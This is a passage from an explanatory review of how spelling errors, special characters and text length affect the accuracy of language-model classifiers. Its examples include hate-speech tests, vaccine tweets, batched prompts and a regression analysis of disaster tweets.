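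The tokeniser can't have caused the mistakes, because the researchers had already replaced every emoji with a description in words. A direct test would be to classify the same posts again with the emojis removed. If the mistakes remained, something else in those posts caused them.

### Hate speech in altered spelling

Hate speech classifiers have to deal with words that people disguise on purpose. Researchers test this with functional tests, sets of short texts that each check one ability. HateCheck, an English collection from 2021, has 3,728 texts in 29 groups. Some groups contain hateful statements in normal spelling, some contain hateful statements with altered spelling, and others contain harmless texts that resemble hate speech, such as a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it.

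*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports the error rates of three prompted models on each group, averaged over several definitions of hate speech used in the prompt. The first two columns of figures cover hateful texts, and the last covers harmless ones.

| Model | Altered spelling, worst group | Strong dislike, normal spelling | Quoting hate speech to oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
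| Llama 3 | 7.8% | under 6% | 93.8% |
| Flan-T5 | 24.8% | 19.9% | 84.8% |
| Mistral | 33.0% | 25.4% | 76.6% |

Mistral missed up to a third of the statements disguised by altered spelling, but it also missed a quarter of the plainly written ones. Altered spelling added at most about eight percentage points to its error rate and five to Flan-T5's, though this comparison is rough because the groups contain different sentences. Llama 3 looks robust mainly because it labelled so much as hateful, including nearly all the posts that quoted hateful statements to oppose them. Such a model would rarely miss a disguised insult, but if used for moderation it would remove many innocent posts.

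Newer models do better on both kinds of text. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four Chinese models in September 2026. The models had a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful texts and the share of harmless texts labeled correctly, of between 0.953 and 0.966. A model that called everything hateful would score 0.5.

Hy4 Preview, one of the models, missed 32 hateful statements about women, nine of which had altered spelling. The spelling was probably not the cause, because Hy4 labelled the same constructions as hateful when they concerned any of the other six groups in the test, such as Muslims or disabled people. Whether Hy4 classified a statement correctly also correlated with whether it classified the respelled version correctly (0.55, where 0 would mean no connection). Hy4 seems to have misjudged the statements themselves and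 repeated the error on the respelled versions.

Of the 26 texts that all four models misclassified, 24 were insults aimed at individuals or at groups that HateCheck does not protect. The models labelled these insults hateful, but HateCheck's definition excludes them. For these models, disagreement about what counts as hate speech is now a bigger problem than odd spelling.

These results probably understate how much disguising hateful text affects models on a real platform. HateCheck has been public for years, so newer models may have seen its sentences in training. Its alterations are also fixed, while users keep inventing new ones, and its spelling tests leave out hate that people express through emojis.

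Slang is a related difficulty that spelling correction doesn't solve. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built similar tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and the models did worst on the tests based on slang. The researchers left out spelling variations for most languages to simplify the translation, so their results can't show whether slang or spelling variation does more harm.

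### Why one count is not enough

Studies sometimes give the number of special characters in a post as a single figure. The invented flood post shows how little that figure reveals:

> @CountyRescue no drinking watr on Mill Road, 3 kids here 🙏 #MillRoadFlood

The post contains four special characters: an at sign, a comma, an emoji and a hash sign. Deleting the comma would almost certainly leave the label unchanged. The emoji supports reading the post as a plea, which matters for the label "requests or urgent needs" and would matter even more in a sentiment task. The at sign and the hash sign carry little information, but they introduce a name and a topic. The 13 letters of "MillRoadFlood" are not counted as special characters, although they identify the flood. A post whose only special characters are four exclamation marks at the end would have the same count without providing any of this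 information.

A single count of special characters can also hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose half of the posts with special characters contain an emoji that makes them six points easier to classify, and the other half contain a disguised word that makes them six points harder. An analysis that uses only the count would find no effect.

For most posts, emojis are likely to matter most when the task is to classify feelings, and the words inside hashtags when the task is to classify topics. Unusual letters are rare, but they can change the predicted label when they hide the word it depends on. Ordinary punctuation and capital letters matter least, except in numbers and similar expressions. An analysis should therefore count emojis, hashtags, mentions, punctuation and unusual letters separately. When it tests the effect of removing hashtags, it should specify whether it deletes only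 the hash sign or the whole hashtag.

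## Message length: too little text and too much

A researcher can add a typing error or delete an emoji without changing the rest of a post, but changing its length means adding or removing content, which makes the effect of length harder to test. It is also hard to predict whether more text will help. A short post may lack the information that decides its label, while a long post may contain that information but also cover topics that suggest other labels. If a post exceeds the classifier's input limit, the classifier does not process the end. Putting hundreds of posts into one prompt and asking a question about all of them creates a separate problem, because the model has to keep track of every post.

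Some researchers have found that models label longer texts more accurately, some have found the opposite, and some have found almost no difference.

### Too little text

A simple calculation shows why a few words may not be enough. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a post is a request for help or something else. An ideal classifier would start from the odds that any post is a request and update them with each word $x_t$:

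$$\frac{P(\text{request}\mid x_1\dots x_n)}{P(\text{other}\mid x_1\dots x_n)}=\frac{P(\text{request})}{P(\text{other})}\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_t\mid x_1\dots x_{t-1},\text{request})}{P(x_t\mid x_1\dots x_{t-1},\text{other})}$$

Each factor in the product is how many times as likely the next word is in a request as in another post. If one post in ten is a request, the odds of a request start at 1 to 9. Suppose "help" is three times as likely in a request, and "us" is equally likely in both. After "Help us", the odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, so the best choice is "other". If the writer adds "no drinking water", and that phrase is 20 times as likely in a request, the odds become 20 to 3 and the probability rises to 87%.

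Language models do not calculate this product explicitly, but no classifier can recover facts that the writer left out. The example also suggests that classifiers will tend to give short posts the most common label, and so miss posts in rare classes such as requests for help.

Sauvayre, Vernier and Chauvière (2022), in *An Analysis of French-Language Tweets About COVID-19 Vaccines*, fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, on about 1,450 labelled tweets and tested it on 400 others. In one task, the model classified the content of tweets as scientific, political, social, about the writer's own vaccination, or unclassifiable. The odds of a wrong label were 1.86 times as high for tweets under 170 characters as for longer ones (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.86). The published counts imply that the model mislabelled about 42% of the short tweets and 27% of the long ones.

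Those counts also show that short and long tweets tend to have different labels. Subtracting the 168 long tweets from the full test set gives the figures for the 232 short ones:

| True label | Share of short tweets | Share of long tweets | Accuracy, short | Accuracy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassifiable | 23% | 8% | 39% | 46% |
| Scientific | 13% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| Political | 27% | 30% | 76% | 90% |
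| Social | 21% | 23% | 67% | 66% |
| Vaccination status | 15% | 8% | 23% | 36% |

The two hardest labels make up 38% of the short tweets but only 16% of the long ones. If the short tweets had the same mix of labels as the long ones, the model's accuracy on them would be about 68% instead of 58%, compared with 73% on the long tweets. So about two thirds of the gap comes from the mix of labels, and in a test this small the remaining five points could be due to chance. However, the mix is partly related to length. One unclassifiable tweet reads only "A vaccine", which human labellers could not classify either.

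When the same model sorted the same tweets by opinion on vaccination, length made no detectable difference. Perhaps an opinion fits into fewer words than a topic does. Sauvayre and colleagues suggest analysing only long tweets, which raised the F1 score for content from 62.9 to 72.4. This may suit a study of public debate, but it discards more than half of the tweets, and an emergency service can't ignore short messages.

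Miranda e Silva, Rodrigues and Vital Brazil (2026), in *On the interface between linguistics, computer science and psychiatry*, also found more errors on short posts. They fine-tuned BERT on Reddit posts to predict whether the writer had reported a diagnosis of schizophrenia. The dataset had 31,278 posts, half from a control group, and the model was right about 70% of the time. Correctly classified posts were longer on average, but whether and how the model was wrong accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in post length.

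The posts that the model correctly attributed to people with the diagnosis were on average 19 words longer than the ones it missed, but the control posts it classified correctly and incorrectly did not differ significantly in length. People with the diagnosis wrote longer posts in this dataset, averaging 39 words against 31, so the model may have learned to use length itself as a clue. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model would then have misclassified mainly the longer control posts.

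The topic mattered too. The model did better on forums such as r/Advice, where people explain a situation, and worse on r/pics, where they comment briefly on a picture. Much of the information missing from those comments is in the picture, and a longer comment might not supply it. The model also did badly on r/CasualConversation, although posts there averaged about 42 words.

### Too much text

The clearest evidence that long texts cause errors comes from anthropologists' descriptions of rituals, which are very different from social media posts. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven prompted models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, 567 of these descriptions, with a median length of 653 words. They asked the models whether each ritual had features such as dancing or a funeral function. The best F1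 score across 115 features was only 0.41, and the models scored lower on longer descriptions.

Longer texts made the models slightly better at finding features that were present but worse at rejecting features that were absent. An increase in length of one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds of finding a present feature by 1.08 and the odds of correctly rejecting an absent one by 0.58. For example, a model that finds 60% of present features in a text of average length would find about 62% in the longer text. A model that rejects 90% of absent features would reject about 84%, so its false alarms would rise from 10% to 16%. Since 84% of the features were absent, the added false alarms outnumbered the additional features found.

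Goodall and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more passages that superficially resemble a feature. But some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because a single expert labelled nearly all the features and could have overlooked some in a long text. In a smaller dataset, two human coders were much more likely to miss a feature than to report one that was absent.

A long Reddit post could cause similar errors. Someone might describe last year's flood, complain about an insurer and mention that a neighbour once needed rescuing. These details could lead a model to classify the post as a request for help, although the writer is not asking for anything.

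### Text beyond the input limit

Fine-tuned classifiers cut off their input at a preset length. For BERT, this is at most 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 English words, and developers often choose a lower limit to save time. If someone describes a flood for 500 words and asks for drinking water in the last line, BERT does not receive the request. Typing errors use up the limit slightly faster because they split words into more tokens.

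An ordinary post on X is too short for truncation to matter. It probably made little difference in the schizophrenia study either, because the posts averaged about 47 tokens. Truncation matters more for long Reddit posts, and for any post if the limit is very low. A program can cut text without warning, so truncation is easy to overlook, and the human label may depend on the part that the model never received.

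One remedy is to split a long post into pieces, classify each one and flag the post if any piece triggers the label. This lets the classifier read the end of the post but increases false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces, and its errors on different pieces are independent, a harmless post of five pieces has a 9.6% chance of being flagged. A prompted model with a large input limit avoids truncation, but it can still raise more false alarms on longer texts, as the ritual descriptions show.

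### Why the studies disagree

*Optimised knowledge distillation for efficient social media emotion recognition* (Hussain, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an emotion classifier that cuts tweets at 128 tokens made errors most often on very short and very long tweets. Its error rate was 25.1% for tweets under 20 tokens, 12.3% for 20 to 50 tokens, 17.8% for 50 to 100 and 28.4% above 100. This pattern would be expected if very short posts lack information and very long ones contain distractions.

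These figures conflict with the 97.35% accuracy that Hussain and colleagues also report on the same dataset, which is an error rate of 2.65%. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates for the different lengths, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The length figures may come from a different model or from a selection of difficult tweets. The pattern is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it.

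In *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities*, however, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that overall accuracy stayed fairly stable across lengths when they had GPT-4o label Chinese hotel reviews as positive, neutral or negative. They grouped reviews of up to 500 characters by length and, where possible, chose 200 reviews with each label for every group so that the mix of labels would not change with length. They ran short of suitable reviews above 290 characters. Accuracy varied more for individual labels, especially for short negative reviews.

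In their main experiment, the same researchers asked six models to predict each review's exact rating from 1 to 10. Every model had a smaller average squared error on reviews of 50 characters or more than on shorter ones. When GPT-4o read reviews from Taiwan as plain text, its typical error (the square root of that average) was 2.0 points on short reviews and 1.4 on long ones. A few words may be enough to show that a guest was happy, but not whether the guest gave an 8 or a 10. The researchers did not balance the ratings between short and long reviews in this experiment, so some of the difference may come from the reviews' ratings rather than their length.

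Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, found almost no relationship between length and error. Four small open models sorted reports of events in Nigeria and Cameroon into six types, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. With about 1,000 reports per country, the rank correlation between report length and errors was always between -0.06 and 0.06, about what chance alone would produce. The longest reports had fewer errors than average, but there were only 17 for Nigeria and 2 for Cameroon. The reports come from a conflict database with strict rules for recording events, so a short report probably describes a simple event, whereas a short tweet may leave out much of what happened.

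Much of the disagreement comes from other differences between short and long posts in each dataset. Short French tweets more often had hard labels, and short Reddit comments came more often from forums about pictures. Platforms also differ in what counts as long. The cutoff in the French study was 170 characters, while half of the ritual descriptions had more than 650 words. If accuracy first rises with length and then falls, tweets and ritual descriptions could give opposite results that are both correct. Regression, as used on disaster tweets, can adjust for only some of these differences.

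### Cutting the same text shorter

A better way to isolate the effect of length is to shorten the same text and classify each version, so that the writer, topic and correct label stay the same. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, where the task was to predict a writer's first language from their English. They took 1,350 essays by English learners and 270 transcripts of spoken English, and gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the first 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 words of each text, then the full text.

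The study used two methods. In the first, the model chose a language from a list. In the second, the researchers put a sentence before the text that named a candidate language $\ell$, such as Turkish, and added up the log probabilities that the model gave to each of the text's $T$ tokens:

$$S(\ell)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid \text{sentence naming }\ell,\;x_1\dots x_{t-1})$$

The prediction was the language with the highest total. This is the earlier calculation in logarithmic form, assuming every language is equally likely at the start. Each extra token adds a little evidence.

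With both methods, accuracy generally rose as the models received more text. The gains were often large between 50 and 150 words and smaller after that, with a few small drops at intermediate lengths. With full texts, the 70B model using the second method reached 96.0% and 92.0% on the two sets of essays and 84.1% on the transcripts.

This is stronger evidence that more text helps than any comparison between short and long posts, but it applies to social media only indirectly. Even the shortest version, 50 words, is longer than a typical post on X. If the gains are steepest at the short end, shortness may reduce accuracy more for posts of 10 or 20 words than this experiment shows. Clues to a writer's first language are also spread throughout an essay, so each extra sentence is likely to contain some. Recognizing a request for help may depend on one phrase, and accuracy would then jump when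 the text includes that phrase and stay flat or fall as more text is added.

The same method would work on long Reddit posts. Comparing the first 100 words with the last 100 would also show how much a classifier loses when it is given only the beginning.

### Adding the post being replied to

Many short posts are replies, and a reply such as "Exactly, all of them" means little without the post it answers. A system can supply that post as extra input. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) tested this on 7,388 English and Danish replies from Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a far-right network. They fine-tuned four multilingual models to judge whether each reply was hateful, whether it was constructive and whether it agreed with the earlier post. They trained each model once on the reply alone and once on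 both posts, with a marker between them.

The first two columns of figures give F1 averaged over the three tasks. The last two give F1 for the "hateful" label alone.

| Model | All tasks, reply only | All tasks, both posts | Hateful, reply only | Hateful, both posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 large | 81.6 | 82.0 | 65 | 67 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 81.3 | 81.6 | 63 | 62 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa base | 80.6 | 78.6 | 58 | 53 |
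| mmBERT base | 79.0 | 79.3 | 55 | 37 |

With both the earlier post and the reply as input, three models gained less than half a point on average and one lost two points. The test set contained roughly 1,500 replies, so gains this small could easily be chance. mmBERT also became much worse at identifying hateful replies, which the averages don't show. It may have attributed hostile words in the earlier post to the reply. The replies averaged 32 tokens and the pairs 84, so most of the text in a typical pair came from the earlier post, which the model was not supposed to label.

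More surprisingly, the earlier post helped little with agreement, a label that depends on it by definition. Three models gained one or two points and one lost two. The best model reached 71 without the earlier post, probably because people often make their agreement or disagreement clear in the reply itself. The labels may also have limited the gain, since the human annotators often disagreed. Their consistency on agreement in the English tweets was 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

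Dencker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which context did improve the detection of replies that counter hate speech. Context is probably most useful for the few replies that make no sense without it, so an average over all replies would barely show the benefit.

### Hundreds of posts in one prompt

Someone who wants to know how many posts about a flood are requests for help may paste them all into a chatbot and ask. Every post may be short and clear, yet the answer can still be wrong. Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework*, tested this with 470 questions about eight sets of labelled tweets, covering tasks such as sentiment, hate speech, emotion and stance. They drew samples of 10 to 1,000 tweets, removed the labels and gave each model the whole sample with a question. The questions were of four types:

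- Existence: does any tweet express anger?
- Comparison: do more than 30% of the tweets express love?
- Count: how many tweets do not express trust?
- Calculation: what percentage express both sadness and anger?

The models were best at existence questions, did worse on comparisons and struggled with counts and calculations. Above about 500 tweets, the open-weight models became much worse at every type of question, and the commercial models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also struggled with numerical questions.

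The type of label also mattered. Qwen3.5 397B had an average macro F1 across all sample sizes of 0.795 on yes-or-no questions about sentiment and 0.704 on questions about the writer's stance towards a particular target. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 0.34.

Truncation is an unlikely cause, because 500 tweets at about 30 tokens each come to only 15,000 tokens, well within these models' input limits. The test was demanding because the models had to label and count hundreds of tweets without writing anything down before answering "yes", "no" or a number. Models that reason before they answer might do better.

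These results also combine two kinds of error, since a model may misread individual tweets or lose count of those it read correctly. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) separated the two by first giving 16 models each item on its own and keeping only the items that every model got right. They then put 2 to 2,000 of these items into one prompt and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews, so any failure came from handling many items at once.

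The models gave the right total slightly less often as the number of items rose from about 20 to 100, and noticeably less often above 200. At 2,000 items, they were right less than 20% of the time. Averaged over all tasks and sample sizes, GPT-5 gave the right total 81.8% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.3% and Llama 3.3 70B 39.0%. Shuffling the items made little difference. The number of items affected success more than the total length of the text did, so 400 short posts are probably harder to count correctly than 100 posts that are four times as long.

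Part of this collapse comes from requiring an exact total. If a model has a 99% chance of labeling each item correctly, and its errors are independent, it labels every item correctly 37% of the time in a batch of 100 and less than 1% of the time in a batch of 500. The total can be correct more often than that because some errors cancel out, but even a very small error rate per item makes an exact total hard to reach in a large batch. Shi and colleagues used a more forgiving measure for numerical questions, the distance from the correct number relative to the sample size, and still found a clear decline above 500 tweets.

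The simplest solution is to classify each post in a separate prompt and count the labels with an ordinary program. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, this would have given nearly perfect totals, because every model had already labelled every item correctly when shown it alone. Separate prompts cost more because each one repeats the instructions. If that is too expensive, batches of fewer than 20 posts are safer than batches of several hundred.

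## Disaster tweets: all three features in one analysis

Most studies change or count one feature at a time. Imran and colleagues analysed typing errors, special characters and length together, in tweets people wrote during real disasters. They released the study in December 2024 and presented it at the ACM Web Conference in April 2025. They conclude that all three features impair language models' performance, but their figures clearly support this only for length.

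### The tweets, the models and the scores

The tweets come from the test portion of HumAID, which covers 19 disasters in 11 countries. Imran and colleagues dropped the vague class "other relevant information", which left nine labels. They report 15,160 tweets, but that is the size of the whole test set, about a fifth of HumAID's 76,484 tweets (*A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, 2026). Alam, Qazi and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in *HumAID* (2021), list about 2,370 test tweets in the dropped class, so the analysis probably covers some 12,800.

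The six models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral. All six received the study's prompt described earlier, and Llama 2 and Mistral also got extra instructions to keep their answers short. Imran and colleagues ran every model without worked examples and then with one, three, five and ten examples per class, except that ten did not fit into Llama 2's input limit. These are the overall F1 scores:

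| Model | No examples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.762 | 0.755 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.737 |
| GPT-4 | 0.750 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.703 | 0.734 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.661 | 0.699 | 0.681 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.628 | 0.598 | 0.543 | 0.516 | 0.521 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.562 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.504 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.534 | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.481 | 0.457 |

Examples improved only GPT-3.5's results, by at most 3.8 points. The other models did best without them, and Mistral lost up to 11 points. Imran and colleagues suggest that the added text may confuse the smaller models, and that tweets within a class vary too much for a few examples to represent them.

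As a baseline, Imran and colleagues quote an F1 of 0.78 for fine-tuned RoBERTa, slightly above GPT-4o, but the two scores aren't comparable and can't show which model is better. Alam and colleagues trained a separate RoBERTa classifier for each disaster, weighted each F1 by class size and averaged the 19 results. A single RoBERTa classifier for all the disasters scored 0.760. The language models' scores seem to be macro F1, which isn't weighted by class size. With weighting, recall would equal accuracy, but GPT-4o's recall was 0.760 and its accuracy was 0.801. Weighting favours common labels, which tend to be easier to classify, but RoBERTa also had to recognise the vague class that Imran and colleagues dropped.

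### Logistic regression and odds

To find out which features go with mistakes, Imran and colleagues used logistic regression. The StockTwits study used the same method to classify posts, but here the thing to predict is whether the language model labelled a tweet correctly. The method works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If $p$ is the chance of a correct label and $x_1$ to $x_8$ are counts of eight features in the tweet, the regression assumes that

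$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\beta_8x_8$$

A computer then finds the coefficients $\beta$ that make the observed pattern of right and wrong labels most probable. Adding one to a count $x_j$, with the other counts unchanged, multiplies the odds of a right label by $e^{\beta_j}$. A negative coefficient means the language model more often mislabels tweets with more of that feature.

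Imran and colleagues began with 17 features and removed some that closely tracked others, such as the number of words, which rises and falls with the number of characters. They ran the regression for GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, both without examples:

| Feature (count per tweet) | GPT-4o | p-value | Mistral 7B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept ($\beta_0$) | 1.6471 | <0.001 | 1.3295 | <0.001 |
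| Typos | −0.0575 | 0.077 | −0.0457 | 0.113 |
| Special characters | −0.0115 | 0.241 | −0.0146 | 0.091 |
| Characters | −0.0017 | <0.001 | −0.0037 | <0.001 |
| Numbers | 0.0125 | 0.083 | 0.0239 | <0.001 |
| Hashtags | 0.0335 | 0.032 | 0.0308 | 0.022 |
| Mentions | 0.0287 | 0.112 | 0.0702 | <0.001 |
| Face emojis | 0.0996 | 0.695 | 0.1462 | 0.515 |
| Heart emojis | 0.2166 | 0.185 | 0.2719 | 0.057 |

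The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero. Imran and colleagues name three features as impairing performance, but only length has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it does for both models.

Dividing the significance threshold by eight, to correct for the eight features tested in each model, lowers it to about 0.006. Length remains significant for both models, and numbers and mentions remain significant for Mistral, but hashtags are no longer significant.

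### How large the effects are

The coefficient for characters looks small because it gives the change in log odds for a single character. For a tweet of 100 characters with all other counts at zero, GPT-4o's log odds are 1.6471 − 100 × 0.0017 = 1.477, which corresponds to an 81% chance of a correct label. At 250 characters, the log odds are 1.222 and the chance is 77%. The same calculation for Mistral gives 72% and 60%.

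The published coefficients are rounded, and the standard errors for length appear as 0.000, but dividing each coefficient by its published z-value recovers the missing digits. If we take the chance at 100 characters as given, the range for the longer tweet is about 75 to 79% for GPT-4o's 77% and about 57 to 63% for Mistral's 60%. The decline is therefore very unlikely to be luck, and it is modest for GPT-4o and considerable for Mistral.

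Each typo multiplies GPT-4o's odds of labeling a tweet correctly by $e^{-0.0575}$, or 0.94. For the 100-character tweet, this lowers the chance of a correct label by just under one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 0.89 to 1.01, or from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.1. Mistral also loses an estimated one point or so per typo, with a similar range.

One special character lowers GPT-4o's chance of classifying a tweet correctly by about 0.2 percentage points. Ten lower it by 1.8 points, but the interval for that estimate ranges from a loss of five points to a gain of one. Heart emojis have the largest coefficient in GPT-4o's table apart from the intercept, but the estimate is very uncertain, probably because few tweets contain them.

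Each coefficient describes a change in one count while the others stay the same, which seldom happens in practice. Adding "#MillRoadFlood" to a tweet adds one hashtag, 14 characters and, if Imran and colleagues counted the hash sign, one special character. For GPT-4o these changes sum to 0.0335 − 14 × 0.0017 − 0.0115, or about −0.002. So the positive coefficient for hashtags does not mean that adding a hashtag makes a tweet easier to classify.

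### What the result for typos means

Typos in these tweets probably do a little harm, but this regression is too imprecise to confirm it. The p-value of 0.077 is not evidence that typos are harmless, because if each typo really lowered GPT-4o's score by the estimated point, a study with this much data would reach the 5% threshold only about four times in ten. The estimate also agrees with the controlled tests, which suggest a loss of very roughly one to three points on posts that contain misspellings. The result doesn't support Imran and colleagues' description of typos as a significant challenge. The two models' similar estimates are weaker confirmation than they seem, because both come from the same tweets and the same typo counts.

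Imran and colleagues do not explain how they counted typos. If they used a spell checker, it would have flagged many names. One HumAID tweet about the 2018 floods in the Indian state of Kerala mentions Chenganoor, Alapuzha and Idukki. A spell checker could count these as three typos, although at most one is a misspelling ("Alappuzha" is the usual form). Random miscounting tends to push a coefficient towards zero, so it could hide a real effect. But names from Kerala appear mostly in tweets about Kerala, so the typo count may partly measure which country a tweet came from.

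The way Alam and colleagues built HumAID may also have removed some of the worst misspellings. A simple word-based classifier first discarded tweets it judged unrelated to humanitarian aid, and it was more likely to discard garbled ones. Crowd workers then labelled 109,612 tweets, about 30% of which were dropped because too few workers agreed on a label. Barely readable tweets were probably dropped more often than others. A model working on unfiltered posts might therefore lose more accuracy to typos than the regression suggests.

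### Long tweets come from different disasters

The statistical evidence is much stronger for length than for typos, but the explanation for the length result is uncertain. Twitter doubled its limit from 140 to 280 characters in late 2017, partway through the period the dataset covers. Alam and colleagues report that tweets averaged 14 to 16 tokens (here, roughly words) in the ten disasters of 2016 and 2017, and 23 to 28 in the nine disasters of 2018 and 2019. A tweet of 250 characters almost certainly comes from one of the later disasters, so the regression partly compares earlier disasters with later ones.

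These groups differ in disaster type as well as length. About 95% of HumAID's flood tweets date from after the change, but 78% of its earthquake tweets date from before it. Imran and colleagues found that the GPT models did best on earthquakes, with macro F1 scores up to 0.76, and worst on floods, where no score exceeded 0.70. Some of the apparent harm from length could therefore come from the difference between floods and earthquakes.

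It is hard to say how much, because the regression counts correct labels while these scores are macro F1. Ativo and colleagues link low scores on the Kerala floods largely to the mix of labels. More than half of the training tweets from Kerala concern rescue, volunteering or donations, so the other classes are small, and small classes affect macro F1 much more than accuracy.

Longer tweets may also fit several labels. Alam and colleagues allowed only one label per tweet to save effort, even when several applied. A long tweet that describes a flooded road, asks for boats and thanks volunteers has one official label, and a model that picks another defensible one is counted as wrong. Annotator agreement offers slight support for this. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, averages 0.57 for the ten earlier disasters and 0.54 for the nine later ones.

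Length had a stronger effect on Mistral than on GPT-4o in the disaster tweets, but Muki and Owolabi found almost no relationship between length and error when Mistral 7B classified conflict reports. Their result makes it less likely that Mistral simply handles longer text badly, though it doesn't settle the question.

### The missing label

The regression also leaves out the tweet's true label, even though labels differ in difficulty and surface features. Imran and colleagues show that tweets about injured or dead people contain many numbers, messages of sympathy contain many heart emojis, and requests for help contain many mentions. Suppose a model is right on 90% of casualty reports and 70% of other tweets, whether or not they contain numbers. If casualty reports make up half of the tweets with numbers and a tenth of the tweets without, the model is right on 80% of the tweets with numbers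 and 72% of the rest. The regression would then give numbers a positive coefficient, although they have no effect on accuracy.

The invented flood post about Mill Road shows how this omission affects a single prediction. It has 73 characters, one typo, four special characters, one number, one hashtag and one mention. From these counts, the regression predicts an 82% chance that GPT-4o labels it correctly, and correcting "watr" would raise that by less than a point. The post's label matters far more than its spelling. The post is a request for help, and GPT-4o mislabelled 24% of all requests as "rescue, volunteering or donation effort", so it was right on at most 76% of them. In a sample of these mistakes, Imran and colleagues found that the model often confused calls for volunteers and donations with volunteering that was already under way.

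The scores for individual classes need caution because they conflict with other figures in the paper. GPT-4o's nine zero-shot class scores in the appendix average 0.86, but its overall macro F1, which should equal that average, is 0.762. In the introduction, all the GPT models score below 0.60 on requests, while the appendix lists 0.68 to 0.71.

Goodall and colleagues' analysis of ritual descriptions shows how useful it can be to include the task in a regression. The kind of feature that a model had to find mattered most. Models had 90% lower odds of detecting a feature with several possible values than one that was either present or absent. Length was the strongest predictor among the properties of the text itself.

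### Hashtags in the middle of a sentence

Imran and colleagues also sorted tweets by whether their hashtags appeared only at the beginning, in the middle, or only at the end. Error rates were often higher for tweets with hashtags in the middle, most clearly with GPT-4, GPT-4o and, when it was given examples, GPT-3.5. Hashtags at the end made little difference, and hashtags at the beginning noticeably changed the scores of only some models. Imran and colleagues think a hashtag in mid-sentence probably disrupts the sentence and confuses the model.

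This explanation is possible but far from established. The results are F1 scores shown in charts, without a significance test, and the groups contain different tweets. The middle group is also defined less strictly than the other two, so it may include tweets with hashtags in several places, which are probably longer. A hashtag in the middle of a sentence often replaces an ordinary word, as in "Roads closed in #Kerala", where deleting the hash sign leaves a normal sentence. Classifying such tweets with and without the sign would test the explanation directly.

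### English-speaking and other countries

All six models scored higher on tweets about the 11 disasters in English-speaking countries than on tweets about the eight elsewhere. GPT-4o did best on the second group, with a zero-shot F1 of 0.76. That almost equals its score on all tweets, so the gap between its scores on the two groups is probably small. Mistral did best among the open models on the second group, with an F1 of 0.62 when given five examples per class. This is puzzling, because its overall score with five examples was only 0.516, and it supposedly scored even higher on the first group.

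The comparison is weak evidence of how well models understand people who learned English as a second language. It groups tweets by the country of the disaster, and Alam and colleagues kept only English tweets, whoever wrote them. Some of the tweets from Mexico or Greece may come from journalists, aid workers or tourists. The English-speaking group has 11 disasters only if it includes Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish. The groups also differ in the kind of disaster. Four of the five earthquakes are in the non-English-speaking group, and six of the seven hurricanes are in the English-speaking group.

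*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) ran a controlled comparison on writing tasks, keeping each request the same and varying only the fluency of the English, using 190,911 versions of real prompts and 34 open models. The models did not copy misspellings into their answers, but they mirrored the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality, and they gave substantially worse answers to the least fluent prompts. This result may not carry over to classifiers, which return only a label, but it suggests that word choice and structure are worth testing as well as spelling.

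### Newer models on the same tweets

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. No published study seems to have repeated the regression on current models, so it is unknown whether current models still do worse on longer tweets. Ativo and colleagues came closest to repeating the main experiment. On ten of the disasters, their zero-shot GPT-4o scored a macro F1 of 0.641, against 0.612 in Imran and colleagues' results for the same ten. They could not rerun GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Their scores for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 were lower, so a later release does not guarantee fewer mistakes on this task.

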